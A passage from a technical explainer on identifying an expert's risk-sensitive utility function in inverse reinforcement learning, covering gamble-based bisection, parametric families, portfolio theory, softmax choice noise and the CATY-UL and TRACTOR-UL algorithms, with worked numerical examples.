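Continuity determines the remaining values of U. To find U(√2), the observer can take the returns 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on, whose utilities must approach U(√2). If U could jump at √2, its value there might lie anywhere within the jump, and observations at other returns would not determine it. With continuity, a countably infinite set of environments is enough to identify U.

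### Why a finite family always fails

The argument about gaps between returns also applies to several environments together. Let R be the set of returns possible in at least one of the observed environments. If R has a gap, one can change U inside it without changing the expected utility of any policy in any of these environments. The changed utility then belongs to every feasible set, and so to their intersection.

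The utility can thus be identified only if R is dense in [0, H], meaning that every interval between 0 and H, however short, contains a return in R.

Each environment has finitely many possible returns, so a finite family of environments also has finitely many, and these cannot be dense. Any finite family, however carefully designed, would therefore leave infinitely many possible utility functions, although these might all lie close together.

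Varying only the transition probabilities cannot identify the utility, even with infinitely many environments. If the reward function stays the same, every return is a sum of H entries from one fixed table, one for each step, so only finitely many returns are possible. The transition probabilities affect which of these returns occur and how often, but cannot create new ones. Rewards are easier to identify in this respect. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which two environments with different transitions determine an entropy-regularised expert's reward up to a constant.

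Varying only the rewards can be enough. Suppose that q is always ½ and the observer changes the sure return until the expert switches. At the switching point c,

U(c) = ½·U(l) + ½·U(h),

so c lies halfway between l and h in utility. The observer can next find the halfway point between l and c and the one between c and h, which gives a quarter and three quarters of the rise. Continuing in this way divides the rise into steps as small as the observer likes. This determines the shape of U from l to h, but not yet its zero and unit there.

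With H = 2, the observer can do this on the intervals from 0 to 1, from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 1 to 2. The middle interval overlaps the other two, and the curves must agree where the intervals overlap, so the observer can put all three curves on a common scale. The conditions U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2 then fix that scale.

To identify the utility, the expert must face choices between gambles that reveal how the utilities of different returns compare, even if the possible returns are dense between 0 and H. Environments without chance can produce every return in this range, but all permitted utilities lead to the same choices in them.

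### How close finitely many environments come

An observer can locate an indifference probability q* by bisection, starting with q = ½. If the expert takes the gamble, q* is at most ½, and if it takes the sure return, q* is at least ½. The observer then tries the midpoint of the remaining range. Each environment halves the range, so n environments locate q* to within 2^(−n). Observing one action in each environment is enough if the expert always acts optimally and the observer knows the transition probabilities.

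In the first of the three gambles, the expert with utility √(2x) has q' ≈ 0.543. The expert chooses the sure return at q = 0.5, the gamble at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the sure return again at 0.53125. After these five choices, the observer knows that q' lies between 0.53125 and 0.5625.

To see what this implies for U(1), one can rewrite the earlier formula as

U(1)/(H − U(1)) = q'q''/((1 − q'')(1 − q''')).

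The right-hand side increases with each of the three probabilities, and so does U(1). Inserting the lower ends of their ranges therefore gives a lower limit for U(1), and inserting the upper ends gives an upper limit. For the same expert, the limits are:

| Environments per gamble | Environments in total | Lower limit for U(1) | Upper limit for U(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1.372 | 1.490 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.413 | 1.417 |

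This speed depends on choosing each environment based on the previous answer. If the observer fixes ten equally spaced values of q in advance, it can only locate q* to within 1/11, or about 9 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent after ten halvings. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Cheng and colleagues also proposed a way to design environments in 2023, but for experts that assess risk with a different measure, conditional value-at-risk.

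The remaining error is in the values of U between the returns at which the observer has measured it. Let a and b be neighbouring measured returns, a distance Δ apart, and let R now stand for the rise U(b) − U(a). Since U is increasing, U(x) lies between U(a) and U(b) for any x between a and b. Estimating U(x) by the midpoint of U(a) and U(b) therefore gives an error of less than R/2.

If the observer also knows that the slope of U never exceeds some number L, it can narrow the range. U(x) is then at most U(a) + L·(x − a) and at least U(b) − L·(b − x). The distance between these two limits is

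L·(x − a) + L·(b − x) − R = L·Δ − R.

U(x) thus lies in a range no wider than the smaller of R and L·Δ − R. These two bounds add up to L·Δ, so the smaller is at most L·Δ/2. Guessing the middle of the range gives an error of at most L·Δ/4.

For example, with H = 2, L = 2 and measurements every 0.1, the error at returns between the measured ones is at most 0.05. There are 19 measured returns strictly between 0 and 2, and one gamble for each is enough, since the three gambles that determine U(1) also determine U(0.5) and U(1.5). With ten environments per gamble, this takes 190 environments. The small errors in the measured values add to the 0.05.

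The slope of √(2x) grows without limit as x approaches 0. At 0.1 the utility is already 0.447, so monotonicity alone allows an error of up to about 0.22 on the first interval. However, the observer can detect this from its measurements and add returns where the measured rise is large. Since U is continuous, the rises between neighbouring returns all become small once the returns are close enough together. An observer without a slope bound can therefore still reach any accuracy it wants, but it cannot know in advance how many environments it will need.

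### What the method demands

Each environment in the proof contains a single decision followed by a fixed sequence of rewards, so together the environments amount to a questionnaire about gambles, written as Markov decision processes. A bank could use the method almost unchanged if it can put hypothetical choices to its clients, but not if it has only a record of their past investments. The theorem also does not show that watching a driver on a hundred different roads comes close to identifying the driver's utility. Lazzati and Metelli present demonstrations in several environments as a possible solution, but under the density condition the variety of the rewards matters as well as the number of environments.

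The expert must also evaluate each episode on its own. Suppose that the expert with utility √(2x) adds a return of 1 from an earlier episode to its total in the third gamble. The choice between a sure 0.5 and a gamble on 1 or 0 then becomes one between a sure 1.5 and a gamble on 2 or 1. The expert switches at 0.543 instead of 0.707, and an observer unaware of the earlier return calculates a U(1) of about 1.21 instead of 1.41.

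Small lapses from optimality limit how precisely the observer can locate the switch. The gamble's lead over the sure return is

(q − q*)·(U(h) − U(l)).

If the expert overlooks differences in expected utility smaller than τ, its choices are unreliable whenever q is within τ/(U(h) − U(l)) of q*. In the first gamble, U(h) − U(l) is about 0.586, so a τ of 0.01 makes the choices unreliable within 0.017 of q'. The observer gains little after about five halvings, because the remaining range is then as narrow as the unreliable zone.

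A lapse at the start does more damage. If the expert carelessly takes the gamble at q = 0.5, the observer discards the upper half of the range, which contains the true value of 0.543. Later correct answers then move the estimate towards 0.5 without revealing the mistake. Asking the first questions more than once would guard against this.

The observer can also use extra gambles to check whether the expert's choices are consistent. For example, the observer can measure U(0.75) with a gamble on 1 or 0, and again with one on 1.5 or 0.5. An expert with utility √(2x) should switch when the probability of the higher outcome is about 0.866 in the first gamble and 0.307 in the second, and both imply that U(0.75) ≈ 1.22. If the two measurements disagree, no permitted utility explains all the choices, so the intersection of the feasible sets is empty. The expert must then have made a mistake, changed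 its utility or not been maximising expected utility, but the observer can't tell which.

Data from people show such disagreements. *Typos and Corrections for Wakker (2010) "Prospect Theory"* (2016) lists participants' average indifference probabilities for three standard gambles as roughly 0.4, 0.65 and 0.84, where expected utility implies 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An observer who read the utilities directly from these answers would overvalue the middle outcomes by that standard and make the participants look more risk-averse.

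## Which assumptions about the expert make fewer environments enough?

Finitely many environments cannot identify an unrestricted utility function, but an observer who assumes that the function belongs to a particular family can infer all of it from very few choices. Each choice is also more informative if the expert can adjust it continuously, or if the expert chooses with random noise whose form the observer knows. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the observer may infer a precise but false utility function.

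### Risk aversion at a single return

In 1964 John Pratt analysed a measure of how strongly a utility function bends at a given return x. This measure, absolute risk aversion, is

A(x) = −U″(x)/U′(x),

where U′ is the slope of U and U″ the rate at which the slope changes. It is positive where U is concave and negative where U is convex. Multiplying U by a positive number changes both derivatives by the same factor, and adding a constant changes neither, so A does not depend on the scale of U.

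Suppose an expert with x in hand faces a small gamble with mean 0 and variance s². Let m be the most it would pay to avoid the gamble. Approximating U near x gives

U(x) − m·U′(x) ≈ U(x) + ½s²·U″(x), and therefore m ≈ ½s²·A(x).

The utility √(2x), for example, has an absolute risk aversion of 0.5 at x = 1, where an expert with this utility would give up about 0.0025 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 0.1. Relative risk aversion, x·A(x), measures the aversion to gambles that put a given proportion of x at stake.

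Since A is minus the derivative of log U′, integrating it gives the slope of U up to a factor. Integrating the slope gives U up to an added constant, and the conditions U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H settle both. For a smooth utility, recovering U is thus the same task as recovering A at every return. Two common families reduce this task to finding a single number:

| Family | What is constant | Utility |
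|---|---|---|
| Exponential | absolute risk aversion, λ | H·(1 − e^(−λx))/(1 − e^(−λH)) |
| Power | relative risk aversion, γ | H·(x/H)^(1−γ) |

The exponential utility becomes linear as λ approaches 0. The power family here includes only γ below 1, because with γ ≥ 1 utility would fall without limit as x approached 0 and could not satisfy U(0) = 0. When H = 2, √(2x) is the member of the power family with γ = ½, and x⁴/8 is the member with γ = −3.

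### What the choice of a1 says about the parameter

In the two-step environment of Lazzati and Metelli, the lead of a1 over a2 in expected utility is

D = 0.2·U(1) − 0.3·U(1.5) + 0.1·U(2).

For the exponential family, let t = e^(−λ/2). The coefficients 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1 add up to zero, so the 1s in the utilities cancel, leaving

D = −2·(0.2t² − 0.3t³ + 0.1t⁴)/(1 − t⁴).

The bracket in the numerator equals 0.1·t²(1 − t)(2 − t), and the denominator equals (1 − t)(1 + t)(1 + t²). Cancelling 1 − t gives

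D = 0.2·t²(t − 2)/((1 + t)(1 + t²)).

At t = 1 this is −0.05, the lead for a risk-neutral expert. The sign of D is the sign of t − 2, so the expert chooses a1 only if t ≥ 2, which means

λ ≤ −2·ln 2 ≈ −1.39.

The choice still leaves infinitely many utilities, but they form a half-line instead of an infinite-dimensional set. If the observer knew that the expert was indifferent between a1 and a2, λ would equal −2·ln 2, which would determine the whole utility function, including U(1) = 0.4 and U(1.5) ≈ 0.93. Without restricting the utility to this family, the same indifference is compatible with any value of U(1) between 0 and 2.

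Under the power family, choosing a1 instead requires 1 − γ to be at least about 3.08, and indifference implies that U(1) ≈ 0.24. An observer who sees this indifference and assumes an exponential utility would conclude that the expert prefers a gamble on 2 or 0 to a sure return of 1 when the chance of 2 exceeds 20 per cent. An observer who assumes a power utility would put the threshold at 12 per cent. Both have the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed family.

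A single choice can divide the values of λ at more than one point. If all returns are multiples of some unit δ, a tie between two actions is a polynomial equation in e^(−λδ), whose coefficients are the differences between the two actions' probabilities for each return. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive roots is at most the number of sign changes in the coefficients. One root is always 1, which corresponds to the factor 1 − t that cancelled above. A standard gamble has two sign changes, so the expert switches at a single λ. More complicated choices can have several switching points, so the observer may be left with separate intervals of λ.

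### One gamble for the whole curve

With an exponential utility, a single standard gamble is enough. Let the expert choose between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Its indifference probability is

q* = (1 − t)/(1 − t²) = 1/(1 + t), which gives λ = 2·ln(q*/(1 − q*)).

Bisection with ten environments locates q* to within 0.001. If q* is near 0.6, this determines λ to within about 0.01. Without a parametric family, the corresponding procedure in the previous section needed 190 environments and still left errors of up to 0.05 at returns between the measured ones.

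If the expert's true utility is √(2x), however, q* is 0.707. The observer infers λ ≈ 1.76 and a U(1) of 1.71, but the correct U(1) is 1.41. Measuring the same gamble more precisely would not reveal the error.

A second gamble would let the observer reject the exponential family. Suppose the expert chooses between a sure 1.5 and a gamble that returns 2 or 1, so that every return is 1 higher than in the first choice. With an exponential utility, the indifference probability would stay at 0.707, but this expert switches at 0.543. The observer still can't tell which other family is right.

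### Past reward as a test of the family

The second gamble works as a test because an expert with an exponential utility ignores the reward it has already earned. The converse is also true for differentiable utilities. Suppose that past reward y never affects the expert's choices among gambles on future reward z. As functions of z, U(y + z) and U(z) must then rank all gambles identically, so for each y there are numbers a(y) > 0 and b(y) such that

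U(y + z) = a(y)·U(z) + b(y).

Differentiating with respect to z gives U′(y + z) = a(y)·U′(z). If U′(0) is positive, setting z = 0 shows that a(y) = U′(y)/U′(0), and hence

U′(y + z)·U′(0) = U′(y)·U′(z).

The only continuous solutions are slopes proportional to e^(−λx), which belong to exponential utilities or, when λ = 0, to the linear one.

An optimal expert whose strict preferences change with past reward therefore cannot have an exponential or linear utility. This rules out these utilities for the ten people in Lazzati and Metelli's questionnaire whose answers depended on past earnings, unless they were indifferent between the actions. If people take more risks when they have more money, as in the example with 50 and 1,000 euros, their absolute risk aversion decreases with wealth. Power utilities with γ between 0 and 1 have this property, since their absolute risk aversion is γ/x.

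Scaling the returns tests whether an expert has a power utility. Under a power utility, multiplying every return by c multiplies every expected utility by c^(1−γ), so the expert's choices should not change. An expert that accepts a gamble but refuses it when all returns are doubled does not have a power utility.

### Choices that the expert can adjust finely

When the expert chooses from a few options, its choice yields inequalities because the best available option may not be what it would most like. If the expert can vary an amount continuously and chooses a value strictly inside the permitted range, a small change in either direction must have no first-order effect on its expected utility. This first-order condition is an equation, but it requires a continuum of actions, and the environments so far had finitely many.

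For example, an expert with 1 in hand may stake any amount a from 0 to 1. It wins the stake with probability 0.6 and loses it with probability 0.4. The expert maximises 0.6·U(1 + a) + 0.4·U(1 − a), so at an interior optimum

0.6·U′(1 + a) = 0.4·U′(1 − a).

An expert with utility √(2x) stakes 5/13, or about 0.385. The observer learns that the slope of U at 1.385 is two thirds of its slope at 0.615. If the observer also assumes a power utility, γ must be ½.

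If the same expert could stake only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, it would choose 0.5. Any γ between about 0.27 and 0.51 would be consistent with that choice. More closely spaced stakes would narrow this range, and in the limit the constraint on γ becomes the first-order condition.

The equation fails when the expert's stake is at its minimum or maximum. A risk-neutral or risk-seeking expert would stake everything, so the observer would again have only an inequality. The equation can also fail where U has a kink, because the expert may then choose the same stake over a range of odds.

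A single stake compares the slopes at two returns. Green, Lau and Polemarchakis in 1979, and Dybvig and Polemarchakis in 1981, studied when an investor's demand for assets determines the whole utility function without a parametric family. A calculation with small stakes shows how this is possible. Let the expert have w in hand and receive w + aX, where X is a random gain per unit staked. The first-order condition is E[X·U′(w + aX)] = 0. When the odds are almost fair, a risk-averse expert stakes little, and U′(w + aX) ≈ U′(w) + aX·U″(w). Substituting this gives

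A(w) ≈ E[X]/(a·E[X²]).

Suppose the chance of winning in the example is 0.51 instead of 0.6. The expert with utility √(2x) then stakes 0.04. The mean of X is 0.02 and the mean of X² is 1, so the formula gives A(1) ≈ 0.5, which is correct. Repeating this for every amount in hand, w, would reveal A everywhere, and hence U. The observer still needs many values of w, but need not search for an indifference probability at each one.

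### Merton's portfolio rule

In Robert Merton's portfolio problem, the first-order condition applies to an investor who trades continuously between a safe asset with interest rate r and a risky asset with expected return μ and volatility σ. The investor has constant relative risk aversion γ and wants to maximise the expected utility of final wealth.

If the investor always keeps a share α of its wealth in the risky asset, its final wealth has a lognormal distribution. The certainty equivalent of this wealth grows at the rate

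r + α(μ − r) − ½γα²σ².

The second term is the expected gain from taking risk, and the last is its cost to the investor. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = (μ − r)/(γσ²), or γ = (μ − r)/(ασ²).

If the expert has power utility, the risky share observed in one market is enough to determine relative risk aversion. For example, with an excess return μ − r of 0.05, a volatility of 0.2 and a risky share of 0.625, relative risk aversion is 0.05/(0.625 · 0.04) = 2.

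Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, use the same formula to recover the utility x^θ/θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Relative risk aversion is 1 − θ, so their example covers only values below 1. In the market above, such an investor would want more than 125 per cent of their wealth in the risky asset and would have to borrow. The portfolio rule also holds for higher risk aversion, such as 2.

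The inferred risk aversion depends on what the investor believes about the market. If the investor expects an excess return of 0.04, the same risky share implies a relative risk aversion of 1.6. An observer who assumes 0.05 would mistake the investor's lower expectation for greater risk aversion. The observer can make a similar error with investors who leave their portfolios alone for years, because their current share may not be the one they would choose today.

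### From a portfolio to the whole utility function

The observer can drop the power family by recording the risky share at every level of wealth. Just before the final date, the share α(x) of an investor with wealth x reveals its relative risk aversion at that wealth. Integrating gives the slope of the utility of final wealth, up to a positive factor:

U′(x) ∝ exp(−∫₁ˣ (μ − r)/(σ²·y·α(y)) dy).

Two investors who both have wealth 1 and hold 0.625 in the risky asset cannot be told apart by their behaviour at that wealth. When their wealth doubles, one raises the holding to 1.25 and the other keeps it at 0.625. If these patterns hold at every level of wealth, the first investor keeps a constant share of wealth in the risky asset, and their utility function has a slope proportional to x^(−2), which means a relative risk aversion of 2. The second keeps a constant amount in the risky asset, and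 their utility function has a slope proportional to e^(−2x), which means an absolute risk aversion of 2.

The observer can recover the whole utility curve from a single market because wealth in this model can take any positive value, which leaves no gaps between possible outcomes where the utility could change undetected. But the observer needs the investor's policy at all those levels of wealth, and a real account history follows only one path through them.

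The method works only if the investor faces risk. Cox, Hobson and Obłój (2012), in *Utility theory front to back*, first consider an investor who can only spend or save, with no interest and no risky asset. This investor spends wealth at a constant proportional rate k, so one who starts with x consumes at the rate k·x·e^(−kt) at time t. For this to be optimal, an extra unit of consumption must be worth the same at every time. The consumption path does not determine how that value depends on the investor's starting wealth. Cox and colleagues construct utilities with decreasing, constant and increasing absolute risk aversion that all lead to the same consumption.

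With a risky asset, the investor's portfolio supplies the missing comparison. Let c(t, w) be the rate of consumption and π(t, w) the amount in the risky asset at time t and wealth w. Cox and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity and budget conditions, these two functions determine the marginal utility of consumption. At each time, up to a factor that the behaviour also determines apart from a single overall scale, the marginal utility of consuming c(t, w) is

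exp(−((μ − r)/σ²)·∫₁ʷ dy/π(t, y)).

The functions also have to satisfy a consistency condition, which Fischer Black derived in 1968. With subscripts for partial derivatives, it is

π_t = −½σ²·π²·π_ww + (c − rw)·π_w − π·c_w + rπ.

For an investor who keeps a constant share of wealth at risk, so that π = αw, this condition reduces to c = w·c_w, which means consumption must be proportional to wealth. If such an investor spent a larger proportion as it grew richer, no utility function in this model could explain its behaviour, although Cox and colleagues note that a model in which wealth itself brings satisfaction might. Given the consumption rule at all times and the initial investment rule, one can also use the condition to predict later investments without computing a utility function.

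In their investment paper, Cao and colleagues allow more unknowns. The investor has one utility for consumption, another for final wealth, and a discounting scheme that may vary over time, for instance to give more weight to the years in which its children go to college. With a finite horizon, the investor's policies determine all three, up to affine transformations of the utilities. The theorem requires that

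- both policies are continuously differentiable functions of time, wealth and the current discount factor,
- the risky share always lies strictly between zero and its upper limit, and consumption is always below wealth,
- the discount factor does not affect behaviour at the final date, where consumption determines wealth, and
- marginal values at earlier dates differ from those at the final date only by a factor that does not depend on wealth.

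The proof first recovers the utility of wealth from the final portfolio, as above. It then uses final consumption to link this utility to the utility of consumption, and earlier behaviour to recover the discounting. For an infinite horizon, a similar theorem identifies the utility of consumption and the discounting scheme. The observer must know the market's parameters and both policies at all times and levels of wealth. The model also assumes that the utilities are concave.

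These theorems do not directly solve Lazzati and Metelli's utility learning problem. As Lazzati and Metelli point out, Cao and colleagues apply the utility to what the investor receives at each stage rather than to the total. Merton's problem without consumption is closer to utility learning because final wealth is a single total, but the investor's gains are proportional to the amount put at risk instead of being fixed rewards.

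### Choice noise as a measuring scale

The choice frequencies of a noisy expert can reveal differences in expected utility, just as those of an entropy-regularised expert reveal differences in reward. Under softmax choice, an expert picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(J(a)/β), where J(a) is the action's expected utility and the temperature β > 0 sets the amount of noise. For a1 and a2, this gives

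β·log(P(a1)/P(a2)) = J(a1) − J(a2).

Suppose the expert in the two-step environment has utility x⁴/8 and β = 0.05. The lead of a1 is 0.035, so the expert takes a1 about 67 per cent of the time. With u = U(1), v = U(1.5) and ℓ = log(P(a1)/P(a2)), the observer obtains

0.2u − 0.3v + 0.2 = βℓ, or v = (2 + 2u)/3 − (10/3)·βℓ.

The region that remained after an optimal choice of a1 has shrunk to the line v ≈ 0.549 + 0.667u. Because this is one equation in two unknowns, u can still lie anywhere between 0 and about 1.65.

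In longer environments, each combination of state, step and accumulated reward gives k − 1 such equations, where k is the number of actions available there. A softmax expert takes every action with positive probability, so it eventually visits every combination possible in the environment. If it accounts for its own noise when planning, as an entropy-regularised expert does, the value of a later combination equals Q(a) − β·log P(a) for any action a, where Q(a) is the value of taking a there. The observer can substitute this expression step by step to keep all the equations linear in the unknown utilities. If n of the equations are independent, the observer can identify U at n possible returns strictly between 0 and H, but not between those returns.

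For H = 2, three fixed environments determine U(0.5), U(1) and U(1.5). In each, the expert chooses between a sure return and an even gamble:

| Sure return | Gamble | Measured difference in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 or 0 | d1 = U(0.5) − ½·U(1) |
| 1 | 1.5 or 0.5 | d2 = U(1) − ½·U(1.5) − ½·U(0.5) |
| 1.5 | 2 or 1 | d3 = U(1.5) − 1 − ½·U(1) |

Solving the three equations gives

U(1) = 1 + d1 + 2·d2 + d3.

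For √(2x), the differences are about 0.293, 0.048 and 0.025, and the formula gives 1.414. With an optimal expert, the observer had to search over many values of q in each of these gambles, but a softmax expert only has to face one choice repeatedly in each. If β = 0.05 and the observer sees 1,000 choices per environment, the standard error of U(1) is about 0.03.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. One could instead combine the original two-step environment with a choice between a sure 1.5 and a gamble that gives 2 with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise. If D and D′ are the leads of a1 and of the sure return, the two equations give

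U(1) = 2 − 40·D − 12·D′.

This pair also identifies U(1), but it multiplies an error in D by 40. With the same expert and 1,000 choices in each environment, the standard error is about 0.17. Neither environment contains a return below 1, so the observer must infer the value of the first unit from small differences between the steps above it.

### When the observer does not know the temperature

If β is unknown, a 67 per cent frequency of choosing a1 no longer places u and v on a known line, because any pair (u, v) at which a1 is better than a2 produces this frequency for some β. The observer learns only that J(a1) > J(a2), which leaves the same region of possible pairs as an optimal choice would. A frequency of 50 per cent is an exception, because it implies a tie whatever β is.

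The unknown temperature adds one unknown to the whole system, however many environments there are. In the example with three gambles, a fourth choice settles it. Keep the sure return of 0.5 but raise the chance of 1 in the gamble to ¾, and let ℓ1 to ℓ4 be the logarithms of the odds of choosing the sure return in the four environments. Subtracting the fourth equation from the first gives U(1) = 4β(ℓ1 − ℓ4), while the earlier formula gives U(1) = 1 + β(ℓ1 + 2ℓ2 + ℓ3). Therefore

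β = 1/(4(ℓ1 − ℓ4) − ℓ1 − 2ℓ2 − ℓ3).

If the expert chooses between a sure 2 and a sure 0, the difference in utility is known to be 2. But with β = 0.05, the odds of choosing the 2 are e⁴⁰ to 1, so an observer will almost certainly never see the expert choose the 0.

Another convention is to fix β at 1 and leave the scale of the utility free. Cao and colleagues do this in a discrete-time model where the discount factor is unknown and the utility, again applied to the reward at each step, has a known parametric form. They estimate the discount factor and the utility's parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values under which the observed actions are most probable. They prove that the likelihood has zero slope at the true parameters and is concave nearby. This helps a search that starts close to the true parameters, but does not rule out equally good parameters further away.

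The form of the noise matters as much as its size. Suppose an expert with utility x⁴/8 chooses optimally in 90 per cent of episodes and tosses a coin in the rest, so that it takes a1 95 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes softmax choice with β = 0.05 would infer that a1 has a lead in expected utility of 0.147, about four times the true lead of 0.035.

### More risk aversion can mean riskier choices

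Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) object that, in widely used models with this kind of noise, choice probabilities need not vary monotonically with risk aversion. A more risk-averse expert may choose the riskier option more often. The exponential family in the two-step environment gives an example. With β = 0.02, the expert chooses the less risky a2 with these probabilities:

| Absolute risk aversion λ | Lead of a2 in expected utility | Probability of a2 |
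|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.034 | 15% |
| −0.79 | 0.028 | 81% |
| 0 | 0.050 | 92% |
| 0.35 | 0.052 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.028 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.006 | 57% |

An observer who sees a2 in 81 per cent of choices cannot tell a risk-seeking expert with λ ≈ −0.79 from a strongly risk-averse one with λ = 2. Without noise, the optimal action for the exponential family changes at only one value of λ in this environment.

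The probability of a2 falls again because utility runs from 0 to 2 for every expert. A very risk-averse expert gains almost all its utility from the first unit of return, so the differences in utility between returns of 1, 1.5 and 2 become small relative to the noise. Modelling the expert's choices among these returns as nearly random is defensible if it hardly cares which one it gets, but the probability of a2 is then a poor measure of risk aversion.

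Apesteguia and Ballester instead favour a model in which the expert draws a value of the risk parameter λ at random for each choice and then chooses optimally. In the two-step environment it takes a2 whenever λ exceeds −1.39, so shifting the whole distribution of λ upwards never makes a2 less likely. The observer needs to assume the form of this distribution to identify it. If it is normal, two environments with different switching points are enough. Suppose that the expert takes a2 in 90 per cent of choices. In a second environment, where the switching point is λ = 0, it prefers a sure 0.5 to an even gamble on 1 or 0 in 60 per cent of choices. The mean of λ is then about 0.34 and its standard deviation about 1.35. However, an expert of this kind never takes a strictly dominated action, so a single such mistake would refute the model.

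One can also keep the softmax rule and measure utility differences relative to the range of outcomes in each choice, as Wilcox had proposed in 2011. In the two-step environment, this means dividing D by U(2) − U(1), which gives

0.1·(t − 2)/(1 + t).

This expression increases with t and therefore decreases with λ, so more risk-averse experts always take a2 more often. But a unit of noise no longer represents the same amount of utility in every environment, so the observer cannot simply add up measured differences as in the formula for U(1).

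The objection is weaker against an observer who does not infer risk aversion from a single frequency. The experts with λ ≈ −0.79 and λ = 2 correspond to two points on the same line in the plane of u and v, but another environment can separate them. Offered a choice between a sure return of 0.5 and an even gamble on 1 or 0, the expert with λ = 2 almost always takes the sure return, while the other takes it about 5 per cent of the time.

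## What can be learned from finite demonstrations when the utility is not identified?

An observer with a finite record of the expert's behaviour can tell which utility functions are nearly compatible with it and can find one of them, but cannot tell which one is the expert's. Lazzati and Metelli give one algorithm for testing whether a utility is nearly compatible and another for finding one that is. Both require known rewards, recordings of some of the expert's episodes in N environments, and a simulator that draws a next state for any state, action and step.

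### Accepting small losses

The exact feasible set is a poor target for estimation because, as an earlier example showed, an error of 0.001 in a probability can empty it. Lazzati and Metelli therefore accept utilities under which the expert's policy is slightly worse than the best one. The non-compatibility of U in environment i is

C_i(U) = highest expected utility of any policy under U − expected utility of the expert's policy under U.

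The relaxed feasible set contains every permitted U with

C_1(U) + … + C_N(U) ≤ Δ.

At Δ = 0 it is the intersection of the N feasible sets, and it grows with Δ.

Even a small Δ can allow many utilities. If the expert chooses a1 in the two-step environment, the non-compatibility is max(0, 0.3v − 0.2u − 0.2), with u = U(1) and v = U(1.5) as before. This is 0.037 for √(2x), 0.05 for x, 0.038 for x²/2 and 0 for x⁴/8. A Δ of 0.05, one fortieth of the utility scale, allows all four curves, although only x⁴/8 is strictly feasible. Raising Δ from 0 to 0.05 increases the share of admissible pairs (u, v) that remain from 33 to 49 per cent.

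The definition limits the sum of the losses, so the whole tolerance may be used up in a single environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead studies unknown rewards with several imperfect demonstrators, each with its own declared upper bound on how far it falls short of the optimum. A reward remains a candidate if every demonstrator's shortfall under that reward is within its bound.

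Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. It is guaranteed to shrink the set if the new demonstrator's declared bound is below α/z, where z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new one spends outside those pairs. With z = 20 and α = 0.4, any bound below 0.02 is enough. This threshold is small because the rewards are scaled so that all entries of the reward table add up to 1. The constant reward stays in the set however many demonstrators are added.

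### Returns on a grid

The grid of returns that keeps planning tractable also lets a computer store a utility function. Lazzati and Metelli use the points 0, ε0, 2ε0, ..., H, so a utility becomes a list of about H/ε0 values.

If a recorded return lies between two grid points, the algorithms split its probability between them so that the average is unchanged. With a spacing of 0.1, for example, a return of 1.23 counts as 70 per cent of an observation of 1.2 and 30 per cent of an observation of 1.3. When planning, the algorithms round each reward to the grid, so every running total also lies on it.

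Rounding causes little error only if the utility can't change much between neighbouring points. The guarantees therefore require the slope of U to be at most L, which excludes √(2x) because its slope is infinite at 0.

### Testing a candidate utility

The algorithm CATY-UL takes a candidate utility and decides whether it belongs to the relaxed set:

1. It samples every combination of state, action and step equally often in the simulator and estimates the transition probabilities.
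2. It adds up the rewards in each recorded episode, places the returns on the grid and estimates the expert's return distribution.
3. It averages the candidate's values over this distribution, which gives the expert's estimated expected utility.
4. It computes the highest expected utility of any policy by dynamic programming over pairs of state and running total, using the estimated probabilities.
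5. It subtracts the result of step 3 from that of step 4, adds up the differences over all environments and accepts the candidate if the sum is at most Δ.

Suppose an expert with utility x⁴/8 takes a1 in 100 recorded episodes, and 45 of them end with a return of 1, 47 with 1.5 and 8 with 2. These counts are close to the expected 40, 50 and 10. For the candidate x⁴/8, step 3 gives 0.514, and step 4 gives 0.566 if the estimated transition probabilities are correct. CATY-UL therefore estimates the non-compatibility of the expert's own utility as 0.053 and rejects that utility if Δ is smaller than this.

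The observer could do better here by using the recorded action. Seeing a1 once, together with accurate transition probabilities, is enough to compute the expert's return distribution almost exactly. In longer environments, the record may not include the expert's actions in rarely visited situations, and averaging the returns avoids having to guess those actions.

For sufficiently large samples, Theorem 5.1 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, CATY-UL accepts every candidate whose total non-compatibility is at most Δ − ε and rejects every candidate above Δ + ε. Between those bounds, it may accept or reject. An observer who wants to be sure of accepting the expert's utility must therefore choose Δ ≥ ε, and can then be sure of rejecting only utilities with a non-compatibility above 2ε. To be sure of rejecting the linear utility in the two-step environment, the observer needs ε below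 0.025.

### Searching for a compatible utility

TRACTOR-UL produces a utility instead of judging one. Given the same estimates, it starts from any increasing utility on the grid and repeats four steps:

1. Compute an optimal policy for the current utility in each environment.
2. Simulate K episodes of each policy and estimate its return distribution.
3. At each grid point, subtract the expert's probability from that of the optimal policy, add these differences over the environments, multiply by a step size α and subtract the result from the current utility.
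4. Replace the outcome with the nearest list of values that never decreases, has a slope of at most L and keeps the fixed ends.

Step 3 lowers the utility of returns that the current optimal policy reaches more often than the expert does, and raises the utility of those that the expert reaches more often. This is a descent step on the non-compatibility, whose slope is given by the difference between the two return distributions. A policy's expected utility is linear in the values of U, so the maximum expected utility over all policies is convex in them, and so is the non-compatibility. The search therefore can't get stuck in a false minimum. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the average of the utility functions it has visited.

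Suppose the expert in the two-step environment chooses a1 and the search starts at the linear utility, with u = 1 and v = 1.5. Under this utility, a2 is optimal. Compared with a1, its probability is 0.2 lower at return 1, 0.3 higher at return 1.5 and 0.1 lower at return 2. With α = 0.5, the update gives u = 1.1 and v = 1.35, and the projection restores U(2) = 2. The condition v ≤ (2 + 2u)/3 ≈ 1.4 now holds, so a1 is optimal and the search stops after one step. With α = 0.01, it would need 39 steps.

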